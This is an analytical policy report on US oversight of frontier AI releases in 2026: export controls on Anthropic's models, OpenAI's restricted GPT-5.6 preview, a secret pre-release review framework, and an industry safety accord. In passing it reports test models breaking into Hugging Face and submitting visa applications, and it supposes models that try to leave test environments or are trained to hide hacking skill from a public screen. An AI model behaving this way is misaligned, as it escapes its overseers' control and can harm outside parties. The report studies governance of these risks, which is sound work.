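In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He cleared Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if the department cared most about who was using a model, because it could vet a list of organizations but not the general public.

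Before the June 30 letter, Anthropic had trained an additional safety filter, which it says stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards too, its findings do not easily justify the original order.

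In the June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", but did not say which circumstances he meant. On X, he said the two weeks of work had been meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not define alignment.

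### A published control on model weights

The export rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department abandoned that May, was a very different control on AI models. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in EO 14110. The Trump administration said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

| | January 2025 rule | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
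|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply? | Any company exporting covered weights | Anthropic |
| What brought a model under control? | Training compute | The department's decision to name it |
| What needed a licence? | Exporting the weights | Exporting the model or giving any foreign person access |
| Could a developer know in advance? | Yes, from its own records | No |
| How did the control end? | A public announcement | A letter to the company |

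The rule would not have stopped a customer in Oslo from using Fable 5, because the weights would have stayed on Anthropic's servers. The rule also relied on a count of training operations, which doesn't change when someone finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, so the department would have had to amend the rule or use another power to respond to Amazon's report. This inflexibility is the best argument for keeping letters available.

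As a compromise, Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them in a holding category on the control list, so that every developer could see the threshold. Publication would again let developers aim just under the threshold, a problem the startup founder Siméon Campos raised about benchmarks in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

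### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. Sol is the most powerful of the three models in the series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the models to the government beforehand and, "at their request", was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It calls this a "short-term step" that should not become the long-term default.

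OpenAI did not name the officials who made the request. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), an Axios article, cites an unnamed source who said it came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science policy office. It also describes a call on June 24 between Lutnick and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. According to the source, officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI reported less alarming results from its own tests, in which Sol found flaws in two web browsers and some building blocks for attacks but did not produce a complete working attack without human help.

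About 20 organizations had access during the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* and Quartz (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government which partners were participating. In a memo to employees, Altman reportedly wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo suggests much more government control than the public statement does, because approval implies the power to refuse a customer.

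The preview lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released all three models broadly on July 9. A source told Axios that the government had given a "green light" after CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who rejected this description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

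The official was probably right about the law, since no published order prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models within hours, and Lutnick, who had signed the letter that forced the withdrawal, was now asking about OpenAI's model. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat a request as close to an instruction. Officials did not publish a score that GPT-5.6 had to reach or a list of flaws that OpenAI had to fix, so it is unclear what the extra tests had to show.

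### What EO 14409 contributed

Commerce's June 12 letter relied on export-control law and did not need EO 14409. The order's deadline for a cyber benchmark was August 1, so there was not yet a threshold for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to meet. The order's bar on mandatory licensing did not protect Anthropic, because it does not apply to export-control law. Commerce was therefore able to impose a licence requirement on a new AI model ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming one. HSF Kramer's lawyers asked how voluntary the order's review could be after that.

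EO 14409 mattered more to what followed. Anthropic tied its promises to the order's plans, offering designated agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards and agreeing to take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These offers went beyond fixing one jailbreak, and Anthropic made them while it was trying to get two products back on the market, whereas a developer that joined the order's framework freely could negotiate its terms.

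The GPT-5.6 release looks like an early version of the order's process, in which a model goes first to the government, then to trusted partners, then to the public. OpenAI presented the release as an interim step while the framework was unfinished. The White House official cited the order as proof that OpenAI had been free to decide. But under the order, developers and the government select partners together, and the text does not provide for officials to approve customers one at a time. The Next Web (2026) called the access list a step beyond the voluntary framework.

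### Objections and the case for acting quickly

Critics who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI made similar complaints about how the government imposed the restrictions. Hoefer warned that a series of individual decisions can start to work like a rule before anyone has written one. Investors told Axios that they could accept regulation but not constantly changing requirements. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic in mid-June, warned by the end of the month that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The Cato Institute objected that AI companies would have to keep watching for "creative" uses of old laws.

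Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company benefits from this argument, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving the government this power before the letter arrived.

Some critics also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein cites reporting that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This evidence is circumstantial, and somewhat weaker because two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a powerful model. However, they made that request before launch, whereas they threatened Anthropic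 with prosecution three days after its launch.

The first argument for the letter is that the government had to act quickly. If a jailbreak did open up Mythos 5's abilities to anyone with an account, a rule that took months to write would have come too late. Congress gave the Commerce Department a power meant for urgent cases, and the department used it for less than three weeks. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. If that report is right, Anthropic had a way to get the restrictions lifted, even if the public could not see it.

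The need for speed justifies sending the letter before publishing any standard, but it doesn't explain why the department still had not published one when it lifted the controls 18 days later, after its own experts had studied the model. By then it could have stated which kind of jailbreak calls for withdrawal without describing the technique. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, proposed one way to do this. They would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion is Hoefer's incremental-risk test, which favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The department could reasonably choose different criteria or weights, but once it published them, developers would know what kind of finding might force them to withdraw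 a model.

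## The review framework the White House finished but did not publish

By the deadline of August 1, 2026, officials had finished the voluntary framework that EO 14409 ordered. They described it only to selected AI companies, and by early December the White House had still not published it. Outsiders have had to infer its contents from unnamed people who attended briefings, a few on-the-record remarks, and a list of documents the government refused to release.

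### The briefing on August 4

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation that day. Government records that surfaced in October include a version dated July 31, which supports the official's account.

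White House staff went through the text with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies as attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, and cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Staff held more than one meeting that day, so the two accounts may not conflict.

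It is less clear how much the companies knew beforehand. That morning, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details. But Axios had reported the day before that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. Axios reported in September that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so companies that want to follow it are working largely from memory.

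Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people who said the administration did not intend to publish the text. The order doesn't require publication, and it classifies the benchmark for covered models but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Officials had told companies to expect a public event about the framework later that month.

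### What people who saw the text describe

Most of the reported contents come from people who attended the briefings or heard about them, and none of them gave their names.

| Reported content | Reported by | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks | Axios, from several people briefed on the meetings | Fairly far, since no later report contradicts it |
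| The text defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" | Axios and Nolan, each from their own sources | Fairly far |
| Open models are outside the framework | Axios and Nolan | Fairly far |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Axios and Nolan | Fairly far, but neither names the officials |
| Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Axios | Less far, because it is unclear whose employees this means |
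| The text has no process for reporting incidents to the public | Axios | Less far, because only one outlet reported it |

This definition differs from the one in EO 14409, which covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. None of the sources explains how the classified cyber threshold relates to this definition. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they made one.

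The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The framework reportedly covers a model sold through its developer's own servers but not an equally capable open-weight model, although only the first can be withdrawn after launch. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly says it does not restrict open models after their release. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model before release.

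Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. A voluntary process works on companies that want the US government's goodwill, so including them would have brought in few Chinese developers. Excluding open models matters more for American developers, who might have taken part.

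The missing incident process became an issue because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July. At least one of the models was unreleased. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models for review as close to launch as possible, which is too late to prevent an accident during development.

### The lawsuit and the October refusal

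The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agency records, which the agency must release unless an exemption applies. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used it to ask four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) objects that officials are applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities".

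On October 30 the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. The fullest account of the reply is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a small site, but it summarizes a letter and index that Protect Democracy posted, and The Information independently confirms the refusal. The index describes 30 records, totaling 60 pages:

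- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for national security, for information that another statute protects, and for privileged internal communications.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, is the record that the government cites for the framework's legal authority.
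- The other 28 records are emails, and one Commerce Department letter, that tell AI companies which trusted partners have clearance to use a covered model before release. They date from June 25 to September 17.

The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, as the rules sometimes allow, or parts of it may have been classified from the start. But they showed it to company staff on August 4, and there is no report that the staff held security clearances.

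According to the index, officials drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Developers therefore seem to propose customers, and officials seem to clear them. This fits Sam Altman's reported memo about "customer by customer" approval for GPT-5.6. The earliest email dates from the day before that model's preview, over a month before the framework was finished. But the index does not name the models, so the connection to GPT-5.6 is only an inference.

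The government's answer about legal authority is weak. Officials need little authority to ask a company for a voluntary review of its model, but much more to stop the company from serving a customer. A draft executive order could not provide that authority.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed. On December 3, administration officials met with six AI companies to discuss separate voluntary commitments on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set but does not mention the review framework.

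### The testing that outsiders can see

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, was examining models before the order existed. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Tech Jack Solutions, a less established source, says that five developers in total have agreements and that these are separate from the order. That total is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

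CAISI's teams examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, a brief Italian report that gives no source for the claim. The method makes sense because testers want to measure what a model can do, and a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one.

The public may now learn less about the results. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions in passing that, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. This is second-hand and unconfirmed. If it is true, people outside government will depend on developers to learn what CAISI finds, as they did in June when Anthropic reported that CAISI had praised the company's safeguards.

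Developers have confirmed some reviews themselves. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The most important case is GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, which was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He added that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important as models improve.

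Altman spoke on the record about his own company's conduct, so his statement is good evidence that the review took place, but it is weak evidence that the review was demanding. He has an interest in good relations with the officials involved, and "productive" could describe a review that found a flaw or just a pleasant meeting. His mention of the US institute suggests that CAISI took part, even though the order gives it no role. CBS News does not report how long the review took, whether officials designated Astra as a covered model, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Neither the company nor the government has to disclose the results, or even that a review happened, so a developer could keep quiet about a review that went badly.

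### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, published her questions the day after the briefing. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but asks whether the framework creates a real process or just leaves decisions to officials' discretion. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

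De Mooy wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a model's designation as covered, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director reaches a decision. She thinks a developer should be able to predict the outcome before training ends. The reported definition doesn't allow this, because a developer cannot apply "state-of-the-art" without knowing which rivals count and how far behind them a model must be to avoid designation. But no capability test could fully meet her standard, since developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

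Her question about time concerns both the length of a review and what happens when the period runs out. The reports all give a maximum of 30 days, but not the event that starts the period. If a company follows the officials' advice and submits a nearly finished model two weeks before its planned launch, a full 30-day review would delay the launch by 16 days. If the company launches on schedule, officials get only 14 days. Submitting late lets officials test almost exactly what the public will use, but it leaves little time to fix any problems they find.

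De Mooy's remedy is a fixed limit, after which the developer may release the model by default. A review would end in one of five ways:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length while officials gather more evidence;
- restriction under a law that officials must name.

Each outcome would need written reasons. A default to release would change little in law, because a developer can already leave a voluntary process at any time. In practice, it would help developers resist the kind of informal pressure OpenAI faced in June, because officials who wanted more time would have to cite the law that entitled them to it. Officials would still have some power. The June letter to Anthropic, for example, took effect at once.

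De Mooy says that about 100 organizations had early access in August, but there is no public list to check this against. She calls the selection "industrial policy without accountability" because it decides which companies can use the best tools first. The October index shows where officials found the names, but not why they accepted or rejected any of them. Starting from developers' customer lists would also favor existing customers over organizations that wouldn't be listed, such as a rural hospital with no AI contract.

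None of the reports mentions a way to contest a decision, and the order does not provide one. De Mooy asks for notice, written reasons with narrow redactions, a stated way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. She calls these minimum rights in every other regulated field, including export controls. This overstates the protections in export controls, as the unexplained June 12 letter to Anthropic shows. Drug approval, another of her examples, is a better model.

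De Mooy asks officials to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. She also asks for unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. So far officials have published none of this. If they failed to report, she would require them to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the program back to Congress for renewal.

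Her last objection is that the framework examines one model at a time, although some dangers arise when many models share tools, data and memory. She would extend the review to these systems and hold accountable the companies that assemble them, as well as those that trained the models.

### Publishing the threshold and hiding the method

De Mooy argues that the government has already solved a similar problem in export control. For decades it has published the bit length at which encryption products become subject to controls, while keeping its methods for assessing them classified.

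An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and its bit length is the number of digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker might have to try, so a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. A company chooses the length of its keys, so it can compare that length with the threshold to see whether the rules apply, without learning anything about how government codebreakers work.

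For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. The screen might be a published exercise in which a model tries to break into a simulated network of 20 computers without human help. Developers would run it themselves. A model that succeeded would go to the NSA, which would use a secret benchmark to decide whether it was covered. Developers would then know when to expect a review, but not its outcome.

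The comparison with encryption is weaker on evasion. A company that shortens its keys to avoid export controls ends up selling weaker encryption, which is what the controls were meant to achieve. But a developer that trains its model to fail the published exercise may only hide the model's hacking skill. Officials could reduce this problem by making the exercise easy, so that it catches many models, and by adding a compute threshold, which is harder to fake. Some harmless models would then go to the NSA unnecessarily. That is tolerable if the classified tests take days, but a serious problem if they take the full month.

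### Outside assessors and criteria for partners

The Federation of American Scientists points to a different weakness. It reads the order as having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If his staff design a bad test, nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch the mistake.

Its October proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would have the Defense Department appoint as assessors some of its federally funded research and development centers, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would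 assess. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which assessors test the services and officials make the final decision.

On the added time and cost, she replies that the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and qualified staff. This addresses most of the setup cost but does less to address the delay. If a center needed ten days to check the NSA's work on a model, that would use up a third of the access period, unless the two worked at the same time.

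The centers are also more independent of developers than of the government. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, and those relationships do help with access to secrets. But a center that relies on Defense Department funding may hesitate to report that the NSA, which belongs to the same department, has set its threshold badly. The proposal would probably be better at catching technical errors than at catching a threshold that officials had set low to get early use of the models.

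Liu would have NIST consult the heads of the NSA and CISA before publishing its function-based criteria for trusted partners. One criterion might admit any utility that supplies electricity to more than a million people. A utility that officials turned down could then cite the rule, which it cannot do when the only record is a confidential email to a developer.

### The coalition and the advantage to large companies

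Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signatories include conservative and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as consumer groups such as Public Citizen. Many of these groups disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they need to read the rules whether they fear a licensing system or weak oversight.

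In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accept that the government may have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. They argue that Congress also needs these details while it considers its own AI rules. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public also has a right to know how the government interprets the law. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had compared the framework with banking rules, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation.

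The letter also says that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench their models and let them capture the regulator. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same argument that day. A large developer that commented on the draft knows roughly what officials want and whom to call, while a smaller one must guess. People in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing might not opt in because they know too little about the framework. If business customers come to prefer government-reviewed models, companies outside the process will lose sales. Advertising a completed review, which De Mooy suggested developers could do, would increase the advantage of companies in the process unless every developer could get a review.

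Review is a burden as well as a privilege, and Nolan notes that companies trying to catch up may benefit from avoiding it. Most small developers do not have a state-of-the-art model to submit, and some smaller companies attended the August briefing. None of the sources documents a customer choosing a model because it had been reviewed. The preceding argument is strongest for an uninvited company close to the frontier, which may soon have a model that qualifies but has no text to prepare from.

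### What secrecy protects

The best reason for secrecy is to protect the benchmark. If officials published its tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores would no longer show much about a model's ability on new problems. The tasks may also contain working attacks, or flaws that the NSA knows about and the software's makers do not, and publishing those would help the people the review is supposed to stop.

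Some of the framework deserves similar protection. It reportedly covers how the government stores unreleased models and controls access to them, and those details would help a thief. A list of trusted partners would also show hackers which companies hold an unreleased model, and those companies may guard it less well than its developer. Developers also have a commercial interest in keeping their customer lists private.

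| Part of the system | Does the case for secrecy cover it? |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and scoring methods | Yes |
| The exact threshold | Mostly, because a developer could aim just below it |
| Storage and access controls for models | Yes in detail, though not the fact that they exist |
| Names of trusted partners | Partly, at least until the model's public release |
| Criteria for choosing partners | No |
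| Broad categories of dangerous capability | Mostly not, since the order already names cyber capabilities |
| Time limits, possible outcomes and appeals | No |
| Legal authority | No |
| Yearly counts of reviews and results | No, unless there are so few that a count identifies a model |

The government went further in its October letter, saying that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is at least arguable for the emails, which may consist mostly of the partners' names. For the seven-page framework, it would mean that officials could not safely reveal even one sentence about how a developer asks for a review or how long the answer may take. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such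 an important technology. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the judge can read the document privately and decide whether any of it can be released.

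## The September 2026 order, the White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House kept its review framework secret, but it published both of the AI documents that Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026. One was EO 14434, which changes the name that federal agencies use for AI and makes no requests or demands of developers. The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments by developers that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The order does not mention the Accord. Five days after signing them, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

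### A new name with the old definition

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the official publication of EO 14434, requires agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Statutes keep their existing terms, and agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants, so EO 14409 still refers to AI.

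The order also declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Read literally, this could affect a company that writes "AI" in a bid for a federal contract. Arnold & Porter's lawyers advise companies to choose their wording carefully in such documents, but to keep the statutory term when they cite a statute. On October 8, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old name "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty.

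For now, the new name does not change what any rule covers. Except where the law provides otherwise, "super intelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" means in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. The Federal Register text of EO 14179, the January 2025 order on "AI dominance", uses the same definition. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, the definition covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The system takes in information about an environment, builds models from it by automated analysis, and uses those models to formulate options.

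This definition sets no minimum level of ability, so a spam filter that has learned from examples counts as super intelligence under the order. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for a system that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to send Trump proposed legislation with a new definition, which only Congress can adopt. The proposal had to assess whether the new wording should modify, expand or replace the current definition, and include matching amendments to other statutes that use the term. By December 4 there was no public report that the adviser had delivered it. The order does not require publication, so Trump may have received it privately.

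### How a definition changes what a law reaches

Suppose a federal law requires banks to tell loan applicants when AI helped decide their case, and the law uses the current definition of AI. Congress could narrow that definition to systems that match human experts at most intellectual work, or broaden it to include any software that makes or recommends a decision.

| Program | Current definition | Narrower definition | Broader definition |
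|---|---|---|---|
| A large language model that reads applications and recommends an answer | Covered | Perhaps covered | Covered |
| A small model, trained on past loans, that predicts who will default | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A fixed formula that rejects anyone whose debts exceed 45 percent of income | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |

If the small model handles nine of every ten applications, the narrower definition would end most of the notices, even though Congress never debated lending. The broader definition would require notices about a formula that a clerk could apply by hand. The matching amendments matter more than the name because replacing the current definition would also affect every other law that relies on it.

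The administration's public reasoning leans toward a narrow definition. A White House statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes today's frontier systems as doing much more than imitating or automating "discrete aspects of human intelligence". The bank's small model automates one such aspect, judging credit risk, so a definition based on this distinction would exclude it.

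Trump has also tried to get private companies to use the new name. In late November he said that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately explained how, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The SEC could issue staff guidance and question listed companies that ignore it. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech.

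### The Accord's four layers

The Accord begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Its signatories commit to four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | Standard it states | Who judges compliance | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | They are "robust", monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways" | The company's internal team, then its outside auditor | The company fixes the problem |
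| Internal team | It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended" and that the company fixes any issues | The board committee, which receives the team's reports | No stated penalty |
| External auditor or evaluator | It independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended" | The board committee, which receives the auditor's reports | The committee makes sure that the company fixes what the auditor found |
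| Independent board committee | It oversees the other layers and makes sure that the company fixes any issues | Nobody outside the company | No stated penalty |

Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer wants. The controls apply during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The Accord therefore covers more areas than EO 14409, whose classified threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. The Accord also addresses accidents during development, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

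But a company can meet all four commitments without involving the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The Accord also does not define how independent an auditor or committee member must be. A company that learns of a serious failure must fix it, but does not have to pause training, delay a release, or tell anyone outside the company.

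The phrase "as intended" is the closest thing to a substantive test, and each company decides what it intends. For example, one developer might design its monitoring to catch 80 percent of a model's attempts to leave a test environment. If an auditor finds that it catches 82 percent, the monitoring works as intended, even though it misses nearly one attempt in five. If a second developer aims for 99 percent and achieves 97, the auditor has to report a shortfall, even though this monitoring is much better. Until the companies agree on a minimum, the developer with the lower target will find it easier to pass.

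It is also unclear how many companies the Accord addresses. It calls for these controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", including those outside the six signatories, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observes that few companies train such models but many more deploy them. The "and" suggests that the drafters meant companies that do both. On that reading, a hospital that buys a chatbot from OpenAI would not need its own auditor or board committee.

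### Enforcing a promise that carries no penalty

Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it adds no regulatory requirements. The Accord's text suggests only that putting its steps into law "over time" may make sense. The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Joe Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023.

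A company that breaks its commitments could still face legal action under existing laws. Arnold & Porter's lawyers mention that regulators or private parties could bring claims of unfair or deceptive practices, and that the SEC could act if a listed company's departure from its public commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation. Contracts could also bind other companies to the commitments, for instance if a signatory's customers or a government buyer demand the same controls from every supplier. Insurers might take the commitments into account too.

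Such claims would be easier to prove for some promises than for others. If a company announced an outside audit but never hired an auditor, a regulator could easily show it. Proving that the company's controls were not "robust" would be far harder, because the Accord gives no measure of robustness. The enforceable promises are therefore mostly those to set up teams and committees, and keeping them reveals little about whether a model is safe.

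The signatories also promise to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". Crowell & Moring's lawyers warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors that agree on how to develop a product may be limiting competition. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A standard written by a government agency would carry less antitrust risk, because the companies would not be agreeing among themselves.

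### What the Super Intelligence Force has asked for

Trump announced the Force on Sunday, October 4, after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He said it would coordinate the government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". No account of its creation cites an executive order. Its members hold considerable power through their own offices, but the announcement could not give the group new authority over companies.

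Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases against companies for deceptive practices.
- Emil Michael, a vice chair, is the under secretary of war for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

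The charter is known through press reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's report that the Force adopted it at its first official meeting on October 15. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the Accord. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

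Accounts of the 120-day deadline differ. Crowell & Moring describe a report by the Force on AI's risks and opportunities, after it has heard from consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others. Stan describes a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, and a report on risk that the Force will commission from the president's science advisers. That report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The two accounts may describe different reports or the same one. The period ends on February 12, 2027, if counted from the meeting, or February 1 if counted from Trump's announcement.

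That week, the four leaders publicly warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The warning makes a firmer demand than anything in the Accord, but it does not specify how soon a company must report or which incidents count. For example, a developer might discover on Monday that a test model opened an account on an outside website, spend four days working out what happened, and report it on Friday. The warning does not establish whether that is a delay, or whether an unauthorized account is serious enough to report at all. Michael's system may supply a deadline and a list of reportable incidents. As described, it would inform the government, but it is unclear whether the public would learn of an incident.

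### The December milestones

On December 3, members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories. In a statement reported by CNA (2026), the White House announced these dates:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, they will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls".
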